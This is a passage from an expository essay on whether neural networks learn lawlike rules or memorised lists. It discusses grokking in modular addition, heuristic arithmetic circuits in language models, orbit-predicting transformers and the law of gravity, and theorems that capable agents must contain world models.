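sin(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*w*ₖ*a*)cos(*w*ₖ*b*) + cos(*w*ₖ*a*)sin(*w*ₖ*b*)

The result is the point reached by turning through *a* steps and then *b* more. A full turn leads back to the start, so the network never has to subtract 113. It then gives each possible answer *c* a score that depends on cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

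One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. For 55 + 71 at frequency 14, the right answer, 13, scores 1 and the wrong answer 21 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 35, 21 scores −0.99. If all five frequencies counted equally, 13 would total 5 and 21 would total about 1.4.

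Several kinds of evidence support this account. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, its error on the test sums fell. Ablating the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while ablating the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. Removing the five frequencies resembles Evans's test of loss, since all the sums fail together. The ablations alone might only show that these frequencies are something like Davies's nutrient supply, which many separate memories need to survive. But Nanda and colleagues also found the sine and cosine of *a* + *b* in the activations, so these components carry information about the sum.

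The algorithm also predicts the result of a revision test. If a researcher gave 55 the circle positions that belong to 56, the network should answer 14 for 55 + 71, and every other sum containing a single 55 should also come out one too high. With a table, the researcher would have to change each of those sums separately.

### From list to rule during training

Nanda and colleagues found that the network replaced its list with a rule more gradually than the sudden jump in accuracy suggests. At many points in training, they measured the network's error with only the five key frequencies kept, to track the growth of the circular algorithm. They also measured the error with only those frequencies removed, to see how much the network could still do without the algorithm.

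The network's training has three phases. It first memorises the training sums. It then forms the general circuit while the memorised answers are still there, so for thousands of passes it has both a list and a rule. Finally, it loses the memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums jumps only in this last phase. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised answers, which interferes with the general algorithm.

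The list disappears because of weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. A small set of weights that handles every sum incurs a smaller penalty than a large set that handles each one separately. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not show grokking without such a penalty. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also treats the process as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and hypothesises that no other kind matters much for modular addition.

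Other networks have learned similar algorithms. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes grokking and the same trigonometric identities in a network that generates images of the answers. But the task alone does not determine the mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) mentions earlier work in which networks trained with different settings learned qualitatively different ways of adding.

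Networks also learned multiplication on the same kind of clock, but they at first appeared to use nearly every frequency, and researchers suspected a different and less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to looking for patterns suited to addition. On a 113-hour clock, every number except 0 is a power of 3, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 243, which is 17 on the clock. When researchers order the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies matter, and the network turns out to be adding exponents. So a network can have a compact rule that looks disordered when researchers describe it in the wrong terms.

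Nanda and colleagues' network has a tacit rule by the standards of Evans and Davies, although it can't put the rule into words. The rule is much narrower than a person's understanding of clocks. Someone who understands why 55 + 71 is 13 on a 113-hour clock can also work out that it would be 12 on a 114-hour clock. The network generalises perfectly to new sums, but it can't represent what would happen with a different number of hours, because it has no input for that number and its frequencies are all multiples of 1/113.

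### How large language models add

Large language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text, and evidence from models released between 2021 and 2024 suggests that they don't add by one simple method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four open models: Pythia, GPT-J and two versions of Llama 3. It used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and included only those that the models answered correctly.

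They began by using interchange interventions to identify the components that mattered. While the model was processing "226 − 68 =", they replaced one component's activation with its activation for a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. When they then replaced the activations of all the other components with averages, the remaining circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, by a measure based on how strongly it favoured the right answer.

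Nikankin and colleagues then looked at single neurons in the network. In the middle and late layers of the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the arithmetic right. Many of them responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and made every number in that range a more likely answer. It helped a little with 226 − 68, which is 158, as did neurons that responded to other features of the problem. Nikankin and colleagues call the whole collection a "bag of heuristics", where a heuristic is a rough rule that is often useful but not sufficient. By their classification, 91% of the most important neurons for each operation implement at least one heuristic.

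That percentage depends on the categories, which Nikankin and colleagues chose after looking at the neurons' activity. They counted a neuron as a match if the problems that activated it overlapped enough with the problems the heuristic covers. After what happened with multiplication, it's reasonable to ask whether a different description would reveal a single algorithm behind the heuristics. Earlier researchers had found periodic features, like those in the small network, in language models with extra training on arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues accept this finding but think such features are only part of a more complicated mechanism. They also found that the heuristics explained most of the model's arithmetic even early in training, so there is no sign of the late change from list to rule that occurs in grokking.

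*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes similar findings by Anthropic researchers, who studied how Claude 3.5, a model Anthropic released in 2024, computes 36 + 59. One mechanism estimates the sum at roughly 92. Another determines that the last two digits are 95, and a third determines that the last digit is 5. Each mechanism raises the scores of answers that match its result, and 95 gets the highest score. The rough estimate and the last digit would together be enough, because 95 is the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

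If a researcher ablated the mechanisms for the final digits, many sums should come out about the right size but slightly wrong. If the mechanism for size failed instead, the answers might end in the right digits but be much too large or too small. Evans's two speakers don't provide a good model for this, because neither failure looks like losing single entries from a list or losing addition as a whole.

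Davies's definition handles the case better because it treats systematicity as relative to a pattern. One mechanism works out the last digit for many sums, so the model is causally systematic relative to the pattern of last digits. It may still have no single mechanism for addition as a whole. Whether the model has a rule or a list therefore depends on which pattern the rule is supposed to cover.

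The difference matters most for unfamiliar numbers. The column addition that children learn works for numbers of any length, but a neuron that favours results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with seven-digit sums. A collection of such neurons can be perfectly reliable for familiar numbers and fail for larger ones. But these findings concern models that answer immediately. A model that first writes out the columns can apply the rule one digit at a time.

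### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use results like these to distinguish three tiers of understanding in language models. The lowest is conceptual understanding, which a model has when it connects many appearances of the same thing. Their example is a direction in an older Claude model's activations that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input names it in English, describes it in another language or shows a picture of it. When researchers strengthened the activation along this direction, the model turned almost every conversation to the bridge.

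The middle tier, state-of-the-world understanding, consists of connections between concepts that happen to hold, such as the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco. A model might store thousands of these separately, like the entries in Evans's list. In the top tier, principled understanding, one mechanism accounts for many facts that the model would otherwise have to store one by one. The main example is the network that adds on a circle.

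Beckmann and Queloz require more than generality for principled understanding, their top tier. Many language models contain induction heads, small circuits that continue repeated sequences. If "Michael Jordan" occurs earlier in a text, the circuit makes "Jordan" more likely after the next "Michael". It works equally well for random words. Beckmann and Queloz don't count this as principled understanding because the circuit copies whatever came before and doesn't connect facts about the world.

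They think large models usually work by parallel mechanisms, as with 36 + 59. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 uses at least two. "Plays" and "sport" make all sports more likely, while the name makes basketball more likely and the alternatives less likely. A model might give the melting point of copper in a similar way, with "melts" making temperatures more likely and "copper" doing the same for numbers associated with copper. The answer would be right, although no single component would correspond to the fact, let alone to a law.

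A model can also contain a rule that doesn't determine its answer. Beckmann and Queloz describe experiments on syllogisms, arguments that are valid because of their form. Researchers found a circuit that processed the form correctly, but mechanisms that responded to the content could overwhelm it. Models were less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that all apples are fruits. In such a case, finding the circuit would not be enough to show how the model reasons.

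Some critics, including the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, have suggested that a bag of heuristics is too untidy to count as understanding. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people need simple principles because they can keep very little in mind at once, whereas a language model can use a thousand rough rules together. That is a good reason not to require simplicity in a definition of understanding, but it doesn't show that the rough rules would keep working if circumstances changed. Whether a model represents a lawlike relation depends less on how many mechanisms it uses than on whether their combined answers change when they should and stay the same otherwise.

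Untidiness may cause problems in practice, though. In 2025 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues proposed the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which concerns how networks organise what they have learned, not only whether their outputs are right. As Beckmann and Queloz report it, the hypothesis is that training towards one narrow objective encourages scattered mechanisms, which limit a network's ability to generalise, create and learn, and that more open-ended learning would produce more unified ones. If so, two networks with the same outputs today could differ in how well they cope with new cases or further training.

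Beckmann and Queloz point out that narrow training does not always have this effect. Nanda and colleagues' network had a single objective and still learned a compact circuit, helped by a penalty on large weights. But it also had only one task to learn, and it trained on the same few thousand sums 40,000 times.

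## Does a network that predicts orbits represent the law of gravity?

Planetary motion is a harder test than clock addition, because more than one law predicts where a planet will be. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse around the sun. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that pulls the planet towards the sun:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

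Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong.

For a single undisturbed planet, an ellipse and a force give the same positions, but they support different counterfactuals. If the sun's mass doubled, Newton's law would give the planet's new path, but the old ellipse would no longer apply. Good predictions of undisturbed orbits therefore don't show which law, if any, a predictor relies on. In 2025 and 2026, three research groups reached different conclusions about this for small transformers trained on simulated orbits.

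### Predicting orbits almost perfectly

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens). Each system had a sun and up to ten planets with random masses and orbits. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the sun's.

The network received only positions, recorded every week or every six months, and a token for the length of the interval. It never received a mass, a speed or a force. Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins. Each axis ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), so a bin was about 2 million kilometres wide. The network learned to predict the next token, as a language model does.

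The network's predictions for solar systems outside its training data had an R² above 0.9999, where an R² of 1 means that predictions account for all the variation in what they predict. Its squared error a hundred steps ahead was still about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues then tested how the network handles a new task. A learner with only a few examples has to guess the rest, and its inductive bias is the kind of function it tends to arrive at. A physicist who sees a few values of an unknown quantity for orbiting planets, for example, will probably guess that it depends on masses, distances and speeds. Vafa and colleagues argue that a network should extrapolate the same way if it has a Newtonian world model, meaning an internal representation of physical states and of how they change.

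For their test, the inductive bias probe, the researchers define the physical state as the planet's position and velocity relative to the sun and the two masses, which makes six numbers in two dimensions. They add up these numbers with random weights to invent a quantity that depends only on the state. They calculate this quantity for 100 examples and fine-tune a copy of the network on them, which means they continue training it on this new task. The copy then predicts the quantity for other orbits. The researchers repeat this with 100 invented quantities, starting from a fresh copy each time, which gives 100 predictions for each orbit.

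Next they compare orbits in pairs. If the network extrapolates from the physical state, every copy should make similar predictions for two orbits in nearly the same state, and usually different predictions for two in very different states. The second condition matters because a network that always gave the same answer would meet the first. To determine how far apart the predictions for each pair should be, the researchers also train a simple model, the oracle, that receives the six numbers directly.

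The network did badly, often giving similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states. Networks trained to play legal moves in the board game Othello also did poorly on a version of the test.

A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so positions alone don't reveal it. The network might therefore have done poorly because it couldn't know the whole state. To address this, Vafa and colleagues trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses and showed it two values of the invented quantity from each test orbit, but the results were still poor.

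### Five formulas for gravity

They also fine-tuned the original network to predict the force itself. For the planets of our solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces as examples, and it predicted the rest badly.

In a larger experiment, the network learned to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. Vafa and colleagues gave it two true values from each test orbit. Because the masses stay the same along an orbit, the network then only had to infer the effect of distance. They analysed its predictions with symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits the data. The search could combine the masses and the distance using addition, multiplication, reciprocals, exponentials, sines and cosines, so it could easily have produced Newton's law.

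They ran the search on five random samples of the predictions and got five unrelated formulas, including these:

*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁))

*F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁)

*F* ∝ [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/*r* + *m*₂)

Three of the five laws the search found don't include distance. When run on an oracle's predictions, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples, so the method can find the law when the predictions follow it.

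The fine-tuned network probably has no law of gravity, although Vafa and colleagues conclude that it behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. All five samples came from the same network, which computes a single function. If a short formula described that function well, the search should have found much the same formula each time. More likely, no short formula fits the function well, and the search picked up irregularities in each sample.

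### A network that sees only two positions

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) first attributed the failure to the bins. As with the numbers on the clock, nothing in the input indicates which bins are neighbours, so the network has to learn this from the data. Liu and colleagues examined the vectors that the network released by Vafa and colleagues had learned for the bins. The best direction they could find for each coordinate had an R² of only about 0.86. When they used these directions to draw a circular orbit, it came out as four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a network with such a poor map can't work out distances reliably, let alone a force that depends on distance.

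This can't be the whole explanation. The network could hardly predict positions so accurately if it had lost their fine detail, so its later layers must recover what a linear fit to the input vectors misses. But a better map might still make a simple law easier to learn.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained new networks that received the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This caused another problem, because small errors accumulate when a network predicts from its own earlier predictions, and the simulated planet may fall into the sun or fly off into space. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the networks much better at correcting such errors. With the right amount of noise, they predicted orbits more accurately than networks that used bins.

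The last change was to the number of past positions the network could see. Newtonian mechanics needs only two. If the time step Δ*t* is short, the next position is approximately

**x**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**x**(*t*) − **x**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**(*t*)Δ*t*²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term adds the effect of the sun's pull, where **a** is the acceleration, or the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that is given only two positions can therefore predict the next one if it can compute **a** at the planet's current position.

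When Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions, a linear probe could decode the force with an R² of about 0.999, but the parameters of the ellipse with an R² of only about 0.9. These parameters were the lengths of the ellipse's long and short axes, and a vector that gives its orientation and how stretched it is. When the network saw 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and about 0.998 for the ellipse parameters. Networks that saw an intermediate number of positions fell in between. Liu and colleagues call the two-position network Newtonian and the 100-position network Keplerian.

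The figure of 0.999 is weaker evidence for a law than it looks. The equation above makes the acceleration roughly a weighted sum of the last two positions and the next one, and a linear probe computes weighted sums. If a layer contains the last two positions and the network's prediction of the next, the probe could calculate an approximate force that the network never uses. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the supposed force inside the network and check whether the planet's predicted path bends accordingly.

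### Is an ellipse a law?

Liu and colleagues describe the Keplerian network as a curve-fitter that has missed the governing mechanism. But Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses supports counterfactuals, unlike the accidental generalisation about the coins in a pocket. If Mars had started somewhat closer to the sun or moved a little more slowly, its path would still have been an ellipse. Kepler's law does hold under a narrower range of counterfactual conditions than Newton's. For example, it fails when a second heavy body pulls on the planet.

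The two networks should also respond differently to a disturbance. Suppose a rocket engine briefly pushes a planet halfway through the recorded positions. A network that fits one ellipse to all 100 positions would mix two different orbits. A network that uses only two positions would predict accurately again soon after the push ended. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the Newtonian kind of network can handle radically new cases.

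If the long-context network really uses the ellipse parameters, it has a law, though a different one from Newton's. That would be impressive, because it wasn't told about ellipses. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) discusses a system that had more help. Freeborn built Kepler's geometry into the system and trained it on the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, so it only had to find the parameters. It estimated the orbit's eccentricity (a measure of how stretched the ellipse is) as 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. Freeborn considers this a genuine but limited form of understanding, which depends on the assumptions he built in.

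Kepler also found a law relating the size of an orbit to the time a planet takes to complete it. A planet's frequency is proportional to *a*^(−3/2), where *a* is half the length of the ellipse's long axis, so larger orbits take longer. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that frequencies inside an orbit predictor follow this relation, with a fitted exponent of −1.4991. This shows that the network tracks how long each orbit takes, but not that it represents the relation between size and period. Because the simulated planets obey Kepler's law, any internal component that repeats once per orbit would give the same exponent.

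The Newtonian network is also less general than its name suggests. In all of Liu and colleagues' simulations, the sun's pull had the same strength at a given distance, so the network could compute the force from position alone, without representing how it depends on the sun's mass. The clock network was similarly limited to a clock with 113 hours.

A stronger test would make the sun's mass an input, train the network on a narrow range of masses and then test it on others. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) describes a similar experiment on simpler systems, including the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number *x* with λ*x*(1 − *x*). For small values of λ, the numbers settle on a single value. As λ increases, they start to alternate between two values, then four, then eight, and eventually become chaotic. Small transformers trained on a limited range of λ reproduced this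 sequence far outside that range, up to cycles of 128 values. The ratio between successive intervals of λ from one doubling to the next was 4.6687, close to the known limit of about 4.6692. This is much better evidence of a lawlike relation than accurate prediction within the training range.

### Did the test destroy the evidence?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary training does give an orbit predictor information about force, and that fine-tuning then destroys that information. They repeated the orbit experiment with a network of the same size, but they froze its weights rather than fine-tuning them, and trained a linear probe on the activations in one of its later layers.

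On 50 test sets from outside the training conditions, the probe's force predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached 0.45, so much of the first probe's accuracy must come from how the network transforms the coordinates. After the whole network was fine-tuned, its own predictions had a correlation of only 0.05. They were especially wrong for Jupiter, where the correlation was about −0.9, so the network was in effect predicting that the sun pushes Jupiter away.

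Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning altered mainly the deeper layers. In the neurons that changed most, speed and distance became harder to decode, but mass did not. They attribute this to the narrow range of the fine-tuning data. The examples all came from our solar system, so the sun's mass never varied, and the network could reduce its error without keeping everything it had learned about other systems.

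This is a plausible explanation for the solar system test, but it doesn't obviously explain the five strange formulas. In the experiment that produced them, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on thousands of systems with suns of different masses. The inductive bias probe also used examples from many systems. Fine-tuning may have damaged the network in those experiments too, but a single value for the sun's mass can't have been the cause.

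Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more from its original training than it did. Internò and colleagues studied networks that had failed to learn to predict a simulated supernova. A linear probe on the frozen activations could barely decode the explosion's internal energy, with a correlation of about 0.2. Full fine-tuning gave a correlation of 0.71, because the network learned about energy in the process. A fine-tuned network's score therefore depends on what it had learned before, what it lost and what it learned from the new examples.

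The frozen probe avoids this problem, but its correlation of 0.91 doesn't establish that the network represents Newton's law. That correlation corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, and Liu and colleagues could decode force at about 0.9 even from their Keplerian network. The experiments differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a network that represents ellipses and no force could pass Internò and colleagues' test. The original network's context could hold up to 1,000 observations, a length that favours ellipses according to Liu and colleagues' results.

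The probe also did poorly on some real planets. For Venus the correlation fell to about 0.4, and for Uranus the average error was about 70%.

Internò and colleagues say that symbolic regression recovers the inverse-square law from the frozen probe. They list three formulas for the probe's predictions. Only the best one contains an inverse-square term, 0.1/*r*², and it also has a leftover term made of sines. In the simplest, *F* ≈ 1/(1/*r* + 1.16), the force increases with distance. None of the three makes the force proportional to the masses, as Newton's law does. So the search recovered at most the law's dependence on distance.

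Newer evidence suggests that the poor results after fine-tuning also reflect how the network was originally trained. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained several orbit predictors with 7,000 bins and fine-tuned each on 25 examples of the force per orbit. They scored the predicted force directions from 1 (correct) to −1 (opposite), with 0 for a right angle. A plain predictor averaged 0.34. A version that predicted positions relative to the star, and was also trained to predict changes in its own activations, averaged 0.54. When the researchers doubled the star's mass without giving new examples, the scores fell to 0.27 and 0.41.

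If fine-tuning erased whatever a network had learned about forces, how it first learned to predict orbits should have made little difference. But the scores varied a lot between orbits, and each version's score comes from a single training run. The version that predicted orbits most accurately scored only 0.25, less than the plain version, so better prediction didn't make the force easier to learn.

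The findings of Vafa and colleagues and of Internò and colleagues are compatible, because a network can contain information about force without using it when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues measured what the network learns from a few examples, while Internò and colleagues measured what a probe can decode before the network learns anything more. The original network probably contained a good deal of information related to force, but neither group has shown that it contained the law of gravity.

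### From orbits to text

An orbit predictor has to infer gravity from coordinates, whereas a language model's training data includes text about Newton. Vafa and colleagues also tested three leading language models of mid-2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the strength at the other 440. The prompt called the force values "outcomes" and didn't mention force.

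The pattern was visible in the sample prompt, where multiplying the first two given values by the square of the distance yields about 0.0212 both times, as an inverse-square law requires. Most of the models' predictions were still poor. Any of these models could have stated Newton's law if asked, so being able to state the law wasn't enough for them to recognise an unlabelled case of it. However, the experiment covered only five solar systems, and today's models are much stronger.

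Language models can also work out physical laws that don't hold in the real world. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tests them on simulations with altered physics. In one case, a model correctly inferred that the force between bodies was proportional to 1/*r* instead of 1/*r*², and wrote a program that applied this law, so it evidently wasn't just reciting Newton's law. But it missed a constant force that pushed everything north. The program also contains only the rule the model wrote down, and doesn't show what happens in the model's activations.

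Among studies of activations, the closest parallel to the frozen probe is *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (2025), which examined language models that used a series of earlier measurements to predict how physical systems would move. It found that the models' activations contained features that correlated with the system's energy, and that the models' predictions depended heavily on those features. This is evidence that training on text can produce internal quantities like those in specialised physics predictors. This evidence has the same weakness as the evidence from orbits, because a feature can correlate with energy without being part of a law about energy.

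Other parts of the orbit research are harder to apply to text. Liu and colleagues knew that two positions are enough to predict the next one in Newtonian mechanics, so they could limit the network's context to two positions. No equation gives the number of preceding words that determine the next one, and a language model with a context of two words would be useless. The inductive bias probe requires a complete description of the state, which takes six numbers for a planet and its sun. Nobody can write down such a description for a struck match, because endlessly many conditions could keep it from lighting.

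The problem of competing laws also arises for language models. A model could complete almost every ordinary sentence about striking matches by relying on a regularity that holds only where there is air. Its answers would be the same as those of a model that represents how burning depends on oxygen, except in unusual cases such as a match struck on the moon.

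## When does accurate prediction require knowledge of the underlying laws?

Predicting ordinary cases accurately, such as sentences about striking matches on Earth, doesn't guarantee that a predictor knows a law. But it may need one if it has too many facts to store separately, or if it has to handle changed conditions or reach distant goals. General arguments support each of these three possibilities, but they hold under quite different assumptions.

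### When a rule is cheaper than a list

Suppose a model has to give the melting points of 50 kinds of object, such as pans, wires and statues, each of which can be made of any of 20 metals. If each temperature takes 12 bits, a list of all 1,000 melting points takes 12,000 bits. The model could instead store one temperature for each metal, which takes 240 bits, and an instruction to look up the temperature by the object's metal, regardless of its shape. If the instruction takes 200 bits, the total is 440.

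The rule is shorter than the list only if there are enough facts. For pans alone, the list takes 240 bits and the rule still takes 440. With two kinds of object, the list takes 480 bits, so the rule is shorter for two or more kinds.

The facts also have to be regular. Suppose some of the objects contain impurities and melt at other temperatures. Each exception takes 22 bits, 10 to identify the object and 12 to give its temperature. The rule and its exceptions are shorter than the list only if there are at most 525 exceptions.

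Compression alone doesn't favour laws over accidents. If a pocket happens to hold 100 copper coins, "every coin in this pocket is copper" is much shorter than a list of each coin's metal. Compression favours laws when the data are more varied. A learner that encounters a thousand pockets with different contents needs an entry for each pocket but only one for copper's melting point.

A network with enough room to memorise its training examples may do so instead of learning a shorter rule that generates them. The small network that learned clock addition lost its memorised sums only because training penalised large weights. Language models train on far more text than their weights could store word for word, so they have to compress it somehow, but a defeater (a condition under which a law fails to hold) may be too rare for a rule about it to save space.

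### Agents that cope with changed environments

A stronger argument relies on success under changed conditions. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that does well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. A causal model specifies which variables directly influence which others, and how likely each value of a variable is given its direct causes.

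The theorem is about an agent that makes one decision and receives a score. Its regret is the difference between its expected score and the best possible one. The theorem assumes that the decision doesn't affect the other variables that determine the score, so it covers diagnosing a patient but not steering a car. It also assumes that the best decision depends on how the environment works, because otherwise an agent could do well while knowing nothing about the environment.

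The demanding assumption is that the agent does well under every "local intervention" on every variable in the environment, and under every random mixture of these interventions. A local intervention fixes or changes a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the other variables. The agent knows which intervention has taken place but can't practise under the new conditions. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor has to judge the patients' risks without first trying out random decisions.

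In almost all environments, if the agent's decisions are optimal, they determine the exact causal model of everything that influences the score. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that affects how much the score varies but not its average. If the agent has some regret, its decisions determine an approximate model. When the regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it, and the model may omit weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to decide well after such changes.

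The proof uses the points at which an agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent bets on whether a match will light, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. With probability *q* someone wets the match before striking it, and with probability 1 − *q* someone sets it alight with a blowtorch. If a wet match lights with probability *p*, the overall chance of a burning match is

*qp* + (1 − *q*)

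An optimal agent bets that the match will burn if the probability of burning is above ½ and bets against it if the probability is below ½, so it switches at *q* = 1/(2(1 − *p*)). An observer who sees the agent switch at *q* = 5/9 can work out that *p* is 0.1. The observer can then repeat the procedure with a dry match and an intervention that stops it from lighting. If the corresponding probability for a dry match is 0.9, wetness must influence lighting. The agent could not have placed all of these bets correctly without information about this causal relation.

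### Agents that reach distant goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar theorem about agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees the current state and doesn't choose at random. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

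By a world model, Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities. If *P* is the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, the agent's choices determine an estimate *P̂* whose error is at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

The estimate improves as the agent masters longer goals or fails less often.

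Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability 0.3. The robot has to push the door ten times and choose beforehand whether to aim for at most *r* openings or more than *r*. For *r* = 2, "more than 2" is the better choice, with a 62% chance. For *r* = 3, "at most 3" is better, with a 65% chance. The robot's switch from "more than" to "at most" shows that it expects about three successes in ten. With a hundred pushes, its choices would reveal the probability more precisely.

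An agent that meets the theorem's conditions could still be quite wrong about rare events, including defeaters such as someone pumping the oxygen out of a room. If *n* is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error for the sticky door is at most 0.07. For an outcome with a probability of 0.001, the error can be nearly 0.005, about five times the probability.

The number of steps in the goals also matters. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can extract information about the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only at reaching goals in the next step. Such an agent has to pick the action most likely to work, but it doesn't have to estimate how likely that action is to work.

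Even an agent that masters long goals may know less about causes than the agent in the 2024 theorem. Suppose each state includes two variables, *X* and *Y*, and *X* influences *Y* within the same moment. An agent can plan perfectly if it knows how the pair changes after each action, even if it doesn't know which variable influences the other. An agent that has to cope with interventions on *X* or *Y* does need to know this.

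### Extensions from 2026

Two papers from 2026 weaken the assumptions of the 2025 theorem. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below ½. Without this limit, an agent could choose between the two alternatives with equal probability and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also showed that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough for agents that don't choose at random.

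The extension to agents that can't see the whole state applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals are about the hidden states, so the agent may reach a goal without noticing. After its initial choice it can move at random, but it must know the probabilities to make that choice well. If the goals were about what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the hidden world at all, as Cifuentes points out. Text predictors are in a similar position, because training scores them on words, not on the events the words describe.

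*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement that the agent do well on every goal with a limit on its average regret. Richens and colleagues had already found experimentally that this might work. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, they extracted accurate transition probabilities from agents that failed completely at some goals. One part of Nayebi's error bound shrinks as the goals get longer, but another part, proportional to the average regret, does not.

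Nayebi also proved a limit on what such an agent must know. Suppose each of two drugs cures half of all patients. Both drugs might cure the same half, or each might cure exactly the patients the other doesn't. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases. But a patient who recovered on one drug would also have recovered on the other in the first case, and would not have in the second. An agent can therefore know the effects of actions without knowing what would have happened to a particular individual. The two kinds of knowledge coincide if each action has only one possible result in each state, as in Newtonian mechanics.

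### Why a pure predictor escapes

None of these theorems applies to a predictor tested only on data like its training data. For example, predicting storms from a barometer alone requires information about how often a storm follows a falling reading, but not about whether the barometer causes storms, storms cause the reading, or low air pressure causes both. The 2024 theorem would apply only if the predictor also had to be accurate after a change such as someone pushing the needle down by hand.

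The 2025 theorem doesn't apply to the storm predictor, because it requires an agent that chooses actions to reach goals several steps away. The theorem guarantees that the probabilities of what comes next can be inferred from such an agent's choices, whereas an accurate predictor outputs them directly. But these are probabilities for the predictor's data, and they needn't come from a law. In a small environment, even a table with one entry for every state and action would be a perfect world model by Richens and colleagues' definition.

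Language models that also work as agents come closer to the theorems' conditions, since they pursue goals that take many steps in varied settings. But these settings are not finite, fully visible and unchanging, and nobody has measured a model's regret over every goal that the proof uses. The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, which could take the form of a tacit rule or a very long list. Richens and colleagues note that it doesn't show that the agent uses this world model to plan.

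### Entailment in an ideal language model

People choose their words partly according to what follows from them, so text also carries information about entailment. A sentence *x* entails a sentence *y* if *y* is true in every possible world where *x* is true. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat". *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions about speakers, one can determine from the probabilities of texts which sentences entail which.

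Their simplest speaker picks at random among the sentences she believes, with equal probability. For such speakers, *x* entails *y* exactly when

*p*(*xy*) = *p*(*xx*)

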